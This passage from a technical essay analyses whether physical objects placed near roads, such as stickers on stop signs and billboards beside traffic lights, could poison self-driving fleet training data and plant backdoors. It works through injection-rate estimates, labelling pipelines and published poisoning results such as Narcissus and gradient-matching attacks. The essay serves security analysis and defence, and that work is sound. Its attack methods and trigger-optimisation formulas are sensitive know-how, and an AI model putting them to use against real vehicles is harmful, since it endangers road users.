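Many clips of one sign are worth less than the same number of clips of different signs. Statisticians have a formula for a similar problem in surveys, where people from the same household tend to give similar answers. If $k$ observations have an average correlation of $\rho$ with one another, they carry about as much information as

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

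independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, nine clips of a sign would be worth 1.8 independent clips, and no number of clips would be worth more than two. Network training doesn't follow this formula exactly, and nobody has measured $\rho$ for planted objects, so it is only a rough guide.

Developers have their own reasons to remove near-duplicates. Reis and colleagues note that many very similar examples can make a model fit those examples too closely and perform worse on new ones. Software typically converts each recording into a list of numbers, much like the intermediate output in Tesla's patent, and discards a new recording if its list is too close to that of a recording already in the dataset.

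Deduplication could remove every clip of a small sticker from the data. A sticker six pixels wide hardly changes the summary of a whole street scene, so if the dataset already includes the junction from before the sticker appeared, the software may treat the new clips as copies of the old ones. A large, strange object would make the clips more distinctive and more likely to be kept, but a reviewer would also notice it more easily.

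### From passing cars to an injection rate

The number of clips that reach the training set is roughly

$$m = S \times V \times u \times r$$

where $S$ is the number of sites with the object, $V$ is the number of passes at each site by cars that share data, $u$ is the chance that a pass leads to an upload, and $r$ is the share of uploaded clips that developers keep. With $n$ clean clips, the injection rate is $m/(n+m)$, provided that the $m$ clips count as poisoned, which for false-label poisoning requires wrong labels.

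Every number in the following example is invented. Ten stop signs have the same sticker for 90 days. Each day, 20,000 cars pass each sign, 2% of them are from one manufacturer, and half of those owners share data. That gives 200 useful passes a day, or 18,000 per sign over the whole period. If one pass in 1,000 leads to an upload, the manufacturer receives 18 clips of each sign, or 180 in total. It keeps half of them, so 90 enter a training set with 1,000,000 clean clips:

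$$\frac{90}{1{,}000{,}000 + 90} \approx 0.009\%$$

If 20,000 of the clean clips show stop signs, the stickered clips make up about 0.45% of that class. For comparison, Xu and colleagues edited about 5% of their training images in the laser experiment.

The limits in Tesla's patent would hardly affect this result. The 30-minute rule appears to restrict each car separately, so 200 cars could each upload a clip on the same day. Even if the 10-minute rule applied across the whole fleet, it would allow up to 144 clips a day from one location, and each sign in the example produces only one every five days.

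Removing near-duplicates has a larger effect. Suppose it cuts the nine remaining clips of each sign to three, perhaps one by day, one at night and one in rain, and the clean data to 600,000 clips. Suppose also that a cap of two clips per location leaves 500,000 clean clips. The last two rows of the table assume that the sticker confuses the current model and makes an upload ten times as likely.

| Case | Clips with the sticker | Clean clips | Injection rate |
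|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 90 | 1,000,000 | 0.009% |
| Near-duplicates removed | 30 | 600,000 | 0.005% |
| Near-duplicates removed and two clips per location | 20 | 500,000 | 0.004% |
| Uploads ten times as likely, with no removal or cap | 900 | 1,000,000 | 0.09% |
| Uploads ten times as likely, with removal and cap | 20 | 500,000 | 0.004% |

Removing duplicates and applying the cap cut the number of stickered clips by 78%, but cut the injection rate by only a little more than half, because they remove clean clips too. These measures help a manufacturer more if an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than the injection rate.

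The cap also stops the attacker from benefiting from heavy traffic or a filter that favours odd objects. The attacker gets two clips per site however often cars film the sign, so reaching 250 clips would take 125 sites, and a road crew might notice the sticker at any of them. Without the cap, an instruction for every nearby car to upload, like the one in Tesla's patent, could produce 200 clips of a sign in one day, compared with 18 in the original 90 days.

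The result in this example depends heavily on the assumptions. If the upload chance and the share of clips kept were both ten times lower, only about one clip would reach the training set. If only the upload chance changed, and were ten times higher, 900 clips would reach it. Manufacturers could work out these figures from their own logs. An attacker can choose how many sites to use and favor busy roads, but would have to guess the rest.

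## How recordings are labelled and when a planted object gets a wrong label

False-label poisoning needs a wrong label. An attacker who can only change the physical scene can't edit labels, so an honest labelling process would have to mislabel the altered scene, for example by labelling a stop sign with stickers on it as something else. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) describes a backdoor attack in which crowd workers corrupt the labels and leave the images unchanged, but that attack needs dishonest annotators. Attacks that work with correct labels, such as the billboards that Patel and colleagues describe, don't need a labelling error.

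### Human annotators

People still do much of the labelling. Reuters (2026) interviewed nine former Tesla labellers and reported that Tesla's Utah labelling department doubled to about 300 workers in the six months before the company launched robotaxis in Austin in June 2025. Tesla filmed the stop lights, road signs and other features of the robotaxi zone, and the labellers annotated the video.

Professional annotators also labelled *PAVE* (2025), a dataset for evaluating production self-driving vehicles. They drew boxes around traffic signs, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians, and gave each object the same identification number across frames. Experts then reviewed the results.

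This process would almost certainly label a stickered stop sign "stop", because a small sticker doesn't hide the red octagon or the lettering, which people recognise at a glance. If the sign is too far away to read in one frame, an annotator can look at a later frame, and the identification number links the sign across the two.

Annotators make mistakes, and Reuters' sources described monotonous work, low pay and high turnover. But a tired annotator probably mislabels plain signs about as often as stickered ones. Such scattered errors shouldn't create a backdoor unless they affect more than about half of the stickered signs.

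According to the Reuters report, labellers see only the clips that Tesla assigns to them. This would help an attacker, because clips of the same odd sticker at ten junctions could go to ten different people, none of whom would notice a pattern.

The label categories also limit what an attacker can teach a model. For each frame, PAVE's annotators record whether its signs are warnings, prohibitions or indications. Putting a sign in the wrong category couldn't teach a model to read an 80 km/h sign as 110 km/h, because both belong to the same category.

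### Software that sees the whole clip

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that hand labelling is accurate but slow and expensive. Commercial labelling services now use AI to help their annotators. Motional says that self-driving companies need large auto-labelled datasets to supplement their small hand-labelled ones.

CleanTechnica reported that Tesla said at its 2021 AI Day that it had more than 1,000 labellers and still had more data than they could handle. The company had begun running clips of 45 to 60 seconds through neural networks on its servers to label them automatically. Karpathy, then Tesla's director of AI, said that computers are good at reconstructing geometry and people are good at semantics, meaning what things are. Reading a sign is a semantic task, but InsideEVs describes a video in which Tesla's auto-labelling tool marks road signs and traffic lights as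 well as the edges of the road.

*Generating ground truth for machine learning from time series elements* (Elluswamy, Bauch and colleagues, 2021), a patent that Tesla filed in 2019, describes how software can label a clip better than the car could while recording it. Developers use "ground truth" to mean labels that they treat as correct.

The car sends a series of images covering, for example, 30 seconds, along with its position, orientation, speed and steering at each moment. In the main example, a lane line disappears over a hill. Software can locate only the nearest part of the line with confidence in the first image, but each later image shows another stretch from close up. The software uses a stretch from an image only if the certainty for that stretch is above a threshold. Otherwise, it takes the stretch from another image, such as a later one with a better view. It then uses the car's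 recorded movements to join the stretches into one three-dimensional line.

In a later Tesla patent with the same title, the software then attaches the finished label to a single image, typically an early one. This trains the driving network to predict from one distant view what the software computed from the whole drive. Both patents list traffic control signs among the features this method could label.

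The method should also label the stickered stop sign "stop". With the camera from the earlier example, the sign is 30 pixels wide at 50 metres and 150 pixels wide at 10 metres, so the software would rely mostly on the close views. An ordinary sticker rarely makes a good model misread a stop sign that is 150 pixels wide.

If the sticker did mislead the software at close range, the wrong label would go on an early frame that is of little use to the attacker. The sticker is only about 4 pixels wide in that frame, so the driving network might learn to misread plain stop signs instead. The patents also allow for applying one label to the whole clip, but the sticker would be clear in some of those frames and unclear in many more.

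Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has described a similar approach based on lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021) explains that labelling on a server is more accurate than perception in the car because a server can run much larger models and combine views from before and after each moment. *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (2021) compares labels made this way with human labels and trains a smaller model on the server's labels. Its results cover vehicles and pedestrians, which lidar can measure directly, but not the wording on signs.

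More recently, large models have taken on a broader role in training small ones. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes using "teacher" models to train the smaller "student" models in its cars, and the company still uses this method as it moves to fewer, larger models (Waymo, 2026). The teacher's outputs in effect serve as labels, so if an object misled the teacher, the student could learn the same error. Waymo also designs the onboard models to mirror the structure of the large ones, so an object that fools one may be more likely to fool the other.

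Vision-language models can also label clips, but they sometimes describe things that aren't there. In *Strategic Fusion of Vision Language Models*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automatically annotated 1,000 dashcam clips using existing labels, the car's movements and an object tracker. They trained three vision-language models on the clips, then combined the models' answers, giving more weight to the models that had proved reliable.

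A labeller's accuracy can vary a lot between objects. In *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026), the vision-language model Qwen3-VL labelled ten generated robot videos for each of nine objects. It got all ten right for two objects but only one of ten right for another, so the researchers labelled their videos by hand. An attacker would want a consistent error like that on one kind of object. However, the model might do much better on real recordings, because objects in the generated videos sometimes changed into something else (a knife became a block of cheese).

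### Maps, driving behaviour and human review

Labelling software can also use a map, which a sticker on a sign doesn't change. Elluswamy and colleagues mention maps that include speed limits, intersections and school zones. If the map lists a stop sign at a junction but the software labels the sign "speed limit", a developer could have a person look at the clip. Maps go out of date, so a developer can't always trust the map over the label.

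The car's movements are another clue to the correct label. If nearly every driver stops at the junction, the sign there is unlikely to be a speed limit. The patent's method collects speed and braking data, but it is unclear whether any company uses that data to check sign labels. Tesla also trains on human driving, according to Teslarati, and the driver's recorded actions then serve as the label.

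People check at least some automatic labels. For *Deep Generic Dynamic Object Detection Based on Dynamic Grid Maps* (2024), which uses lidar to detect moving objects, researchers labelled 1,450 frames by hand. They also used 3,964 frames labelled by software, after removing those with wrong labels. For a third set, they drove through empty streets at night and labelled no objects, since nothing around the car was moving. A planted object could most easily get a wrong label in this third set, because anything that moved would be treated as not moving, but the driver would probably see it.

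A company can save labour by having people review only the images that the software finds uncertain. If the labelling model gives class $k$ a probability of $p_k(x)$ for image $x$, a simple rule is

$$\hat{y} = \begin{cases} \arg\max_k\, p_k(x) & \text{if } \max_k\, p_k(x) > \tau \\ \text{a person's label} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold such as 0.9. In the earlier entropy example, the model gave a plain stop sign a 98% probability of being "stop", so the rule accepts that label. The sticker lowered the figure to 50%, so that image goes to a person, who labels it "stop".

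A sticker that only lowers the model's confidence therefore brings in a human reviewer, which the attacker wants to avoid. To get a wrong label past this rule, the object has to make the model give the wrong answer with high confidence.

### Objects that mislead people

An attacker might instead look for an object that honest people misread, but it would probably mislead human drivers too. If paint makes a "30" look like an "80" to everyone, the sign is dangerous, but annotators will label it 80 and the model will learn to read it as people do, without acquiring a hidden fault.

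For a backdoor, annotators would have to misread the object in the recording even though people could read it correctly on the road. This could happen if compression blurred the lettering, or if the annotator saw only one frame from a poor angle. Annotators who can step through the clip to a close view are much less likely to make this mistake, and the object would have to cause it repeatedly.

A picture of a sign, for example on an advertisement, is ambiguous in another way. Annotators can see that it is a picture, but how they label it depends on the company's instructions. An attacker outside the company would have to guess those instructions.

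### Objects that mislead the labelling model

Software is easier to fool than people, as the test-time attacks on sign classifiers show. An attacker could compute a pattern that makes the labelling model classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign, then put it on real stop signs so that the labelling software mislabels recordings of them.

But the attacker could then use only patterns that the labelling model already mislabels, whereas a backdoor normally allows a free choice of trigger.

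The attacker also can't test the pattern on the labelling model. Anyone can buy a car and watch how it responds to a sign, but the labelling model runs on the company's servers. The attacker would have to compute the pattern on other models and hope that it also works on the labelling model. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) computes one patch against several object detectors at once, under simulated real-world conditions, to make this more likely. The patch transferred to other detectors better than earlier patches did, but these were ordinary detectors, not large models with access to a whole clip. Earlier physical attacks also mostly failed when Wang, Xie and colleagues tried them on commercial cars.

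If the pattern also fools the current driving model, the attacker can cause an error without poisoning, but poisoning would make the error last longer. A manufacturer would normally fix a misread pattern by training on correctly labelled images of it, but if the labelling software makes the same mistake, the new training data will reinforce the error.

### Experiments with labels guessed by a network

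A non-exhaustive search in early December 2026 found no experiment that used a physical object to make an offline labelling model produce wrong training labels. The closest evidence comes from semi-supervised learning, in which developers label a small number of images by hand and the network guesses labels for the rest, called pseudo-labels, as it trains. Many versions use a confidence threshold like the one above, but they ignore uncertain images instead of sending them to a person.

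In the attacks on this method, the attacker adds images to the unlabelled set but cannot control their labels, much like someone who can change only the scene. The two important differences are that the attacker edits image files, and that the network being trained, rather than a larger model that sees whole clips, predicts the labels.

In *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022) tried five earlier backdoor attacks on five semi-supervised methods, and all failed. One of them, DeHiB, alters images so that the network will predict the label the attacker chose, which makes it the digital counterpart of an object that fools the labelling model. Its success rate was 0%. DeHiB's designers had reported high success, but Shejwalkar and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew much less about the network and its data, though still more than someone placing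 objects at a roadside would know.

Shejwalkar and colleagues then designed an attack that doesn't need wrong labels. They added a grid pattern to images that truly belonged to the target class and relied on the network to label them correctly. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time in most of their tests with only 0.2% of the training data poisoned, a twentieth of the amount used for DeHiB. The grid covered the whole image, though, which an object in the scene can't do.

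Confusing the network doesn't reliably produce one particular wrong label either. In *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*, Connor and Emanuele (2022) distorted small images from CIFAR-10 by increasing amounts and recorded how a trained network classified them. Fewer images kept their true label as the distortion grew stronger, but the wrong labels were spread fairly evenly over the other classes. The distortions weren't aimed at any one class, so a targeted pattern might produce a chosen label more reliably. Their backdoor attacks succeeded up to 96.9% of the time on average, but the poisoned images came from the target class, so here too the attacker could benefit from true labels.

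*Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) produced a wrong label of the attacker's choice by poisoning just 0.1% of the unlabelled data. The attacker adds a chain of blended images that change gradually from an image the network labels confidently to the image the attacker wants mislabelled, and the label spreads along the chain. However, this attack makes the network misclassify one specific image and doesn't plant a trigger. Blends of two photographs also have no obvious equivalent on a road.

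### When frames and sensors agree

Combining many frames removes errors that come and go. Suppose that software labels a sign by majority vote over nine frames, and that it misreads each frame independently with probability $p$. The chance that the vote is wrong is

$$P_{\text{wrong}} = \sum_{j=5}^{9} \binom{9}{j}\, p^{\,j} (1-p)^{9-j}$$

If glare or an awkward angle makes the software misread 20% of frames, the vote is wrong only about 2% of the time. But if a planted pattern makes it misread 70% of frames, the vote is wrong about 90% of the time. Voting therefore makes a wrong label less likely when a pattern fools the software in a minority of frames, but more likely when it does so in most of them. Frames from one drive are far from independent, so both effects would be weaker in practice.

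Repeated views of an object make errors harder to cause, but not impossible. Published patterns often work on single images but not over a car's whole approach to the object. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested leading attacks that hide stop signs from a detector. None of them changed how a complete driving system behaved, for example by making it break a traffic rule. An improved design that accounted for the sign's changing size as the car moves increased the rate of violations by around 70%. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ControlLoc*, extended physical attacks to the software that tracks objects between frames.

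Other types of sensor provide a more independent check, because a printed pattern that fools a camera usually doesn't affect radar or lidar. A developer can use them to catch a label that marks the road as empty when a truck is in the way. This check can also fail. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes an attack by Cao and colleagues that deceived a car's camera and lidar perception together.

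For signs, other sensors help much less, because only the camera can read them. Lidar can confirm a flat panel beside the road and may capture its outline. An eight-sided outline would count against a "speed limit" label on a stop sign. But a 50 km/h sign and an 80 km/h sign have the same outline, so the label depends on the camera images and the model that reads them. Extra cameras and frames don't provide independent evidence, because they all show the same panel with the same sticker. A map, drivers' behaviour or a recording from before the sticker appeared would be more useful.

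A wrong speed limit would therefore probably get past automatic checks more easily than a wrong label for a stop sign. The attacker would still need an object that makes the labelling model misread the number confidently and from most distances.

### Showing annotators a different image

*TransCAB* (2022) describes an attack that works even when annotators correctly label everything they see. Developers usually shrink images before training, and many shrinking methods calculate each pixel of the small image from only a few pixels of the large one. The attacker alters those pixels. At full size, the image might show a person and a bicycle, which the annotator labels correctly. When the software shrinks the image, a second person appears, wearing a particular blue T-shirt. Nobody has drawn a box around this person, so the model learns to treat people in that shirt as background.

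The attack needed only 20 altered images among 14,041. When the researchers chose the 20 carefully, a detector missed people wearing the shirt an average of about 90% of the time across 16 test videos. With one random choice of 20 images, the rate was 59%, partly because the shirt's cartoon bear was hard to see in many of those images.

TransCAB's attacker must know what size the developers will shrink the images to and must change exact pixels in the files. Someone who places objects in a scene can't control exact pixels, because the pixels that record each part of an object change from frame to frame with the position of the car and camera. Compression before upload would probably also disturb such a fine pattern. Shrinking a recording of a stickered stop sign just produces a smaller picture of the same sign.

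## Training on planted objects that are correctly labelled

Honest labelling will usually give a stickered sign its true label, so an attacker who controls only the scene has to place an object with one class while the fleet collects data, and with another class once the trained model is on the road. This can only cause errors towards the class that appeared with the object in training. If stop signs carried the stickers during training, a car might brake for other signs with the sticker, but it would still recognise real stop signs. To make the car mistake a stop sign for something else, the attacker would have to place the object with that other class during training.

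### How an object becomes evidence for a class

Neural networks pick up false cues like this without any attacker. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) mention models that learned to connect waterbirds with water because most photographs of waterbirds have water in the background. Even one picture can have an effect. They also cite a face classifier whose training data included a picture of Tony Blair against a pink background, and which then gave any picture with a pink background a higher probability of being Blair.

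A short calculation shows how strong such a cue could be in principle. If a sticker and the sign behind it count as independent pieces of evidence, then

$$\frac{P(\text{stop} \mid \text{sign, sticker})}{P(\text{limit} \mid \text{sign, sticker})} = \frac{P(\text{stop} \mid \text{sign})}{P(\text{limit} \mid \text{sign})} \times \frac{P(\text{sticker} \mid \text{stop})}{P(\text{sticker} \mid \text{limit})}$$

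where "limit" means a speed-limit sign. In the invented fleet described earlier, about 0.45% of the stop-sign clips showed the sticker. Suppose that similar stickers appear in 0.01% of the speed-limit clips. The last ratio is then 45. If a plain speed-limit sign looks 98 times as likely to be a speed limit as a stop sign, the sticker cuts that to about 2 to 1.

Look-alikes weaken this evidence, though the sticker's rarity does not. If similar stickers appeared on 0.2% of speed-limit signs, the ratio would drop to about 2 and the sticker would have little effect. Fleets film many signs with ordinary stickers, so an object that is common on roads makes a poor cue.

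### Why networks often ignore the object

Networks don't add up evidence in this way, though. As Turner and colleagues' experiments suggested, training changes a network most on images it gets wrong. Let $w$ be the amount that the sticker adds to the network's score for the labelled class, and $p$ the probability that the network currently gives that class. With cross-entropy loss, each image that shows the sticker pushes $w$ upwards in proportion to

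$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = 1 - p$$

For a clear picture of a stickered stop sign, $p$ might be 0.98, so the push is 0.02. In fog, $p$ might be 0.5, so the push is 0.5, which is 25 times as strong. If someone has falsely labelled the clear picture "speed limit", $p$ is perhaps 0.01 and the push is 0.99, about 50 times as strong as with the true label. This is the main reason that training on false labels creates backdoors so easily and training on true labels often doesn't.

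Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *NARCISSUS*, put a BadNets-style trigger on 25 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. The attack success rate was 88.1% when those images had false labels and 2.6% when they had true ones.

More images can make up for the weak effect of each one, but the number needed is very large. With correct labels, an arbitrary trigger succeeded more than 90% of the time only when it appeared on about 70% of the target class's images. At that level, accuracy on ordinary images of that class had fallen from 94% to around 85%, while every other class stayed above 89%, so a developer who compared the classes would notice the drop.

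The invented fleet had 20,000 clean clips of stop signs, so the attacker would have needed about 47,000 stickered clips to reach a 70% share, but got 90.

### A few examples can still leave a trace

Even small numbers of correctly labelled images can have an effect. Yang and colleagues added a fixed pattern to between one and several thousand training images of one class, left the labels unchanged, and trained networks on three collections of 50,000 to 60,000 small images. They then added the pattern to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose by more than 10 percentage points.

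With the strongest pattern, random noise across the whole image, one to three examples were enough for a clear increase on all three collections. Accuracy on ordinary test images barely changed. Small, concentrated patterns generally had less effect than patterns spread over the image, so a sticker would probably work less well.

A sticker can raise the probability of "stop" without changing the network's classification. Suppose a network assigns a speed-limit sign probabilities of 98% for "speed limit" and 1% for "stop". If the sticker adds 2 to the network's score for "stop", that 1% rises to about 7%, and the network still classifies the sign as a speed limit. To change the classification, the sticker would have to add more than $\ln 98 \approx 4.6$. Yang and colleagues' measure can therefore detect a cue that is much too weak to serve as a backdoor.

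They also tried unedited photographs from NICO++, a collection in which every picture has an object and a setting, such as an airplane in autumn. They removed every picture with one setting from the training data, then put back a few that showed a single class. Putting back ten pictures, less than 0.02% of the training data, significantly increased how often the model wrongly predicted that class in five of nine trials.

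This result is encouraging for a scene-only attacker, since the pictures were genuine and the labels true. But a setting like water or grass fills much of the picture, and the researchers made sure no other class appeared in that setting. The statistical test also shows only that errors became more frequent, so they may still have been rare.

Yang and colleagues' theoretical analysis helps to explain when a rare cue matters. In a simplified linear model, a cue takes effect almost as soon as its share of the data rises above zero, provided that the ratio

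$$\frac{\lVert x_{\text{sp}} \rVert^2}{\sigma_{\text{sp}}^2}$$

is large. The numerator is the strength of the cue, and the denominator is the ordinary variation in the features that carry it. A sticker six pixels wide, filmed against changing light and traffic, would score badly on this measure. Weight decay, a common training setting that discourages large parameters, also reduced the effect of rare cues in their experiments, but it never removed them completely.

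### Billboards beside traffic lights

Patel and colleagues' *Bait and Switch* comes closest to testing a scene-only attack on a driving system, although it used only the CARLA driving simulator. In their scenario, a developer has trained a traffic-light classifier in one town and retrains it in a second town, where the lights look different. An attacker installs electronic billboards, or buys advertising space on existing ones, near some of the second town's lights.

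During training, the billboards show a dog when the light is green, a cat when it is red and a fish when it is yellow, and the labels are always correct. Once the retrained classifier is in use, the attacker swaps the pictures so that the cat appears with green, the fish with red and the dog with yellow. The lights work normally throughout.

Patel and colleagues used ResNet18, a standard image network, with three outputs. They saved camera images only when the car was within 35 metres of a light. After training on the first town's 24 lights, the network was 99.57% accurate there but only 65.51% accurate in the second town, which had 37 lights. Retraining it without the attacker's pictures raised accuracy in the second town to 98.25%, even with billboards in the test images, so the billboards themselves were not much of a distraction.

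The next table shows the classifier's accuracy after the swap. The whole-town column includes lights that had no billboard during training, and the last column shows whole-town accuracy when the researchers also moved the billboards by a few metres.

| Lights with billboards in training | Share of the 37 lights | Accuracy at those lights | Accuracy across the town | Accuracy with billboards moved |
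|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 77% | 85% | 84% |
| 5 | 14% | 69% | 75% | 75% |
| 9 | 24% | 64% | 73% | 72% |
| 18 | 49% | 62% | 63% | 60% |
| 37 | 100% | 34% | 34% | 35% |

Poisoning three lights reduced accuracy in the whole-town test by about 13 percentage points, even though most of the lights in that test were not among the three. The network had therefore learned something about the pictures, not just the three junctions. Other billboard pictures worked about as well, reducing accuracy to 64% with 18 poisoned lights.

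The network scored 34%, and it seems to have followed the billboard in most images and the light in the rest. Every billboard picture now stood beside a light of the wrong colour, so a classifier that relied entirely on the billboards would have scored close to zero, and one that ignored them would have scored about 98%. Random guessing among three colours would also give about 33%, but that is probably not what happened here.

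The drop is steep between 18 and 37 lights. When half the lights had no billboard, the network still had to learn to read the lamps. When every light had one, the network could reduce its loss with either cue, and no training image required it to use the lamp. Almost all the traffic lights in a real fleet's data would have no billboard, so the top row is the most relevant. Even its 8% is a far larger share than a few junctions would make up in a national dataset.

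With 18 poisoned lights, retraining only the last layers of the network weakened the attack but did not stop it:

| Share of parameters retrained | Accuracy at poisoned lights | Accuracy across the town |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 73.7% | 77.6% |
| 42% | 65.7% | 69.9% |
| 100% | 62.4% | 62.4% |

Patel and colleagues report the network's accuracy but not which wrong answers it gave, which matters a great deal for safety. With the rotation they tested, a network that followed the billboards would read red as yellow, yellow as green and green as red. Reading red as green would be more dangerous, but would require a different swap. They also don't report the poisoned classifier's accuracy when the billboards were absent, so it is unclear whether a developer's ordinary tests would have exposed the fault.

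The amount of poison was also large. The second town's data contained 12,400 images for each colour, or about 1,000 per light if they were spread evenly, so three poisoned lights would have supplied about 3,000 images. At the simulator's 60 images per second, 1,000 images cover only about 17 seconds of driving. Many were therefore near-duplicates that a fleet operator would discard.

The attack also requires the billboards to change in step with the lights for as long as cars are collecting data. A person labelling the images might well ask why a dog appears at every green light. The network also appears to have processed the whole camera view, so the billboard was not cropped out.

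### Photographs of the right person in sunglasses

The most direct test of correctly labelled objects outside a simulator comes from face recognition. Wenger and colleagues had labelled photographs of other people with the target's name. In *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, Dao, Doan and Wong (2026) instead used correct labels in a comparison they called the "naive" attack. They added photographs of the target wearing sunglasses or a fake beard, labelled with the target's own name, and checked whether the network would give that name to another person wearing the same thing.

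Dao and colleagues trained the face network to recognise 100 people, including ten volunteers who had posed with the triggers. A second network classified 46 kinds of mammal, and they wanted it to classify a cat beside a tennis ball as a koala, or a cat beside a phone as a red panda. They had no photographs of koalas with tennis balls, so for the naive attack they pasted tennis balls into the koala pictures. Each attack used about 30 poisoned images, between 0.2% and 0.3% of the training set.

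The table gives average attack success rates. "Last layer" means the researchers trained only the final layer of an existing network, and "all layers" means they retrained the whole network.

| Trigger and training | Object added, true labels | Turner and colleagues' method, true labels | Real photographs, false labels | Optimised pixel changes, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses, last layer | 0.0% | 1.7% | 99.3% | 95.2% |
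| Sunglasses, all layers | 0.0% | 0.1% | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Fake beard, last layer | 0.0% | 12.6% | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| Fake beard, all layers | 0.0% | 1.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Tennis ball, last layer | 0.0% | 0.5% | 89.9% | 95.1% |
| Tennis ball, all layers | 0.1% | 0.9% | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Phone, last layer | 0.0% | 0.1% | 77.9% | 87.1% |
| Phone, all layers | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.4% | 61.5% |

The first column shows the success rate that an attacker who controls only the scene, and not the labels, could hope for, and it is essentially zero. With false labels, the same kind of photograph succeeded almost every time, so the objects were easy enough for the networks to learn. But learning the objects did not help the networks predict the labels when those labels were correct.

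There may be exceptions. An earlier version of the paper tested five pairs of people, and the naive attack failed completely for four of them. For the fifth, it succeeded between 35% and 82% of the time, apparently because the target's own glasses resembled the trigger. The network had probably already learned glasses as part of that person's appearance, and the added photographs strengthened the association. An object that naturally belongs with a class may therefore be a better trigger than an arbitrary sticker, though one pair of people is weak evidence.

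The experiment also suggests that real recordings of an object poison a model better than pasted copies do, whereas Xu and colleagues' laser experiment had suggested that they don't. With false labels and all layers retrained, images with pasted sunglasses succeeded 17.3% of the time and real photographs 99.5%. For the phone, the figures were 1.2% and 56.4%. Some of the poisoned photographs may also have been among the test photographs, which would inflate the success rate for real photographs, but 30 images are too few to explain gaps this large. Genuine recordings could therefore be quite effective poison if they had false labels.

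### Editing pixels instead of adding the object

The last column of the table shows Dao and colleagues' own attack, which keeps the labels correct and leaves the trigger out of the training images. The attacker takes ordinary photographs of the target and changes each pixel by at most 16 steps on a scale of 255. The edited photographs then affect training in nearly the same way as falsely labelled trigger photographs would.

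Dao and colleagues tried several versions of this. In the most successful one, which they call gradient matching, software looks for edits $\delta$ that minimise

$$1 - \frac{\langle g_{\text{edited}}(\delta),\; g_{\text{false}} \rangle}{\lVert g_{\text{edited}}(\delta) \rVert \; \lVert g_{\text{false}} \rVert}$$

Here $g_{\text{edited}}$ is the direction in which the edited photographs push the network's parameters, and $g_{\text{false}}$ is the direction in which falsely labelled trigger photographs would push them. The expression is zero when the two directions are the same. When the researchers amplified the edits to make them visible, outlines of sunglasses and tennis balls appeared.

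This attack worked as well as false labelling on faces and slightly better on animals. It required editing a fair share of the pictures in the target class. In separate tests with the tennis ball, editing 2.5% of the koala pictures gave a success rate of 16.5%, and editing 30% gave 93.2%.

Someone who can only change the scene cannot do any of this, because the attacker has to read and edit the training files. The attacker also needs to know the design of the victim's network. Edits computed for one network succeeded 81.5% of the time on a network of the same design and less than 1% of the time on three others. Computing the edits on all four designs together largely solved this problem, with success rates of 87% to 94% on three of them and 37% on the fourth.

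### Accidental activation

The earlier version of the paper describes accidental activation as a limitation of this attack, since objects other than the trigger, or people other than the intended wearer, could also cause the network to give the target's name. Wenger and colleagues had already found that other objects could activate a backdoor trained with false labels, when hats and scarves activated one meant for a bandana.

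A scene-only attacker would have less control over this than either team did. With correct labels, the model learns only to associate some feature of the sticker with stop signs, which could be the sticker's colour, its shape, or just that it covers part of the sign. If the model learned a broad cue, graffiti and stray leaflets on other signs might also trigger the association, and the manufacturer would see unexplained errors from ordinary traffic.

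Accidental activation is dangerous because it can make a car brake for a stop sign that isn't there. But it also makes the fault easier to find, and a manufacturer could correct it by adding labelled images of the signs that caused the errors to the training data.

### A patch computed to look like the class

Zeng and colleagues took a different approach to the problem of true labels. They argue that earlier attacks were inefficient because their triggers had nothing to do with the target class, so a network had to learn the association from scratch. Narcissus, their method, computes a trigger that already resembles the class:

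$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \sum_{(x,t) \in D_t} \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\text{sur}}(x + \delta),\, t\big)$$

$D_t$ is a set of images of the target class $t$, $f_{\text{sur}}$ is a stand-in network that the attacker trains, and $\Delta$ limits how visible the pattern may be. The resulting pattern makes images of the class look even more typical of it to a network. The attacker adds the pattern to a few training images of that class, keeps their labels, and later adds it to images of other classes.

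The digital results are striking. Each row of the table compares Narcissus with a BadNets-style trigger, with true labels for both.

| Dataset | Poisoned images | Share of training data | BadNets-style trigger | Narcissus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small images in 10 classes | 25 | 0.05% | 2.6% | 97.4% |
| PubFig, faces of 83 public figures | 3 | 0.024% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, objects and animals in 200 classes | 50 | 0.05% | 0.2% | 85.8% |

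The attacker doesn't need the rest of the training data or the design of the victim's network. The success rate was at least 82% in all nine tested combinations of stand-in and victim network. This is a much weaker requirement than Dao and colleagues', and photographs of stop signs are easy to get.

However, the pattern in these tests covered the whole image, and the researchers made it three times as strong in the test images as in the training images. Both steps require editing the image files. Zeng and colleagues designed a separate square patch for use in the physical world, 8 pixels wide in images 64 pixels wide. They computed it under random changes of position, rotation and colour so that it would still work when filmed.

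They pasted this patch into 50 Tiny-ImageNet pictures of bullfrogs and trained a network on the result. When they then displayed the patch on a phone screen in front of a camera, the network classified the scene as a bullfrog. Networks they had poisoned with a white square or a patch of random noise did not respond to those triggers in the same way.

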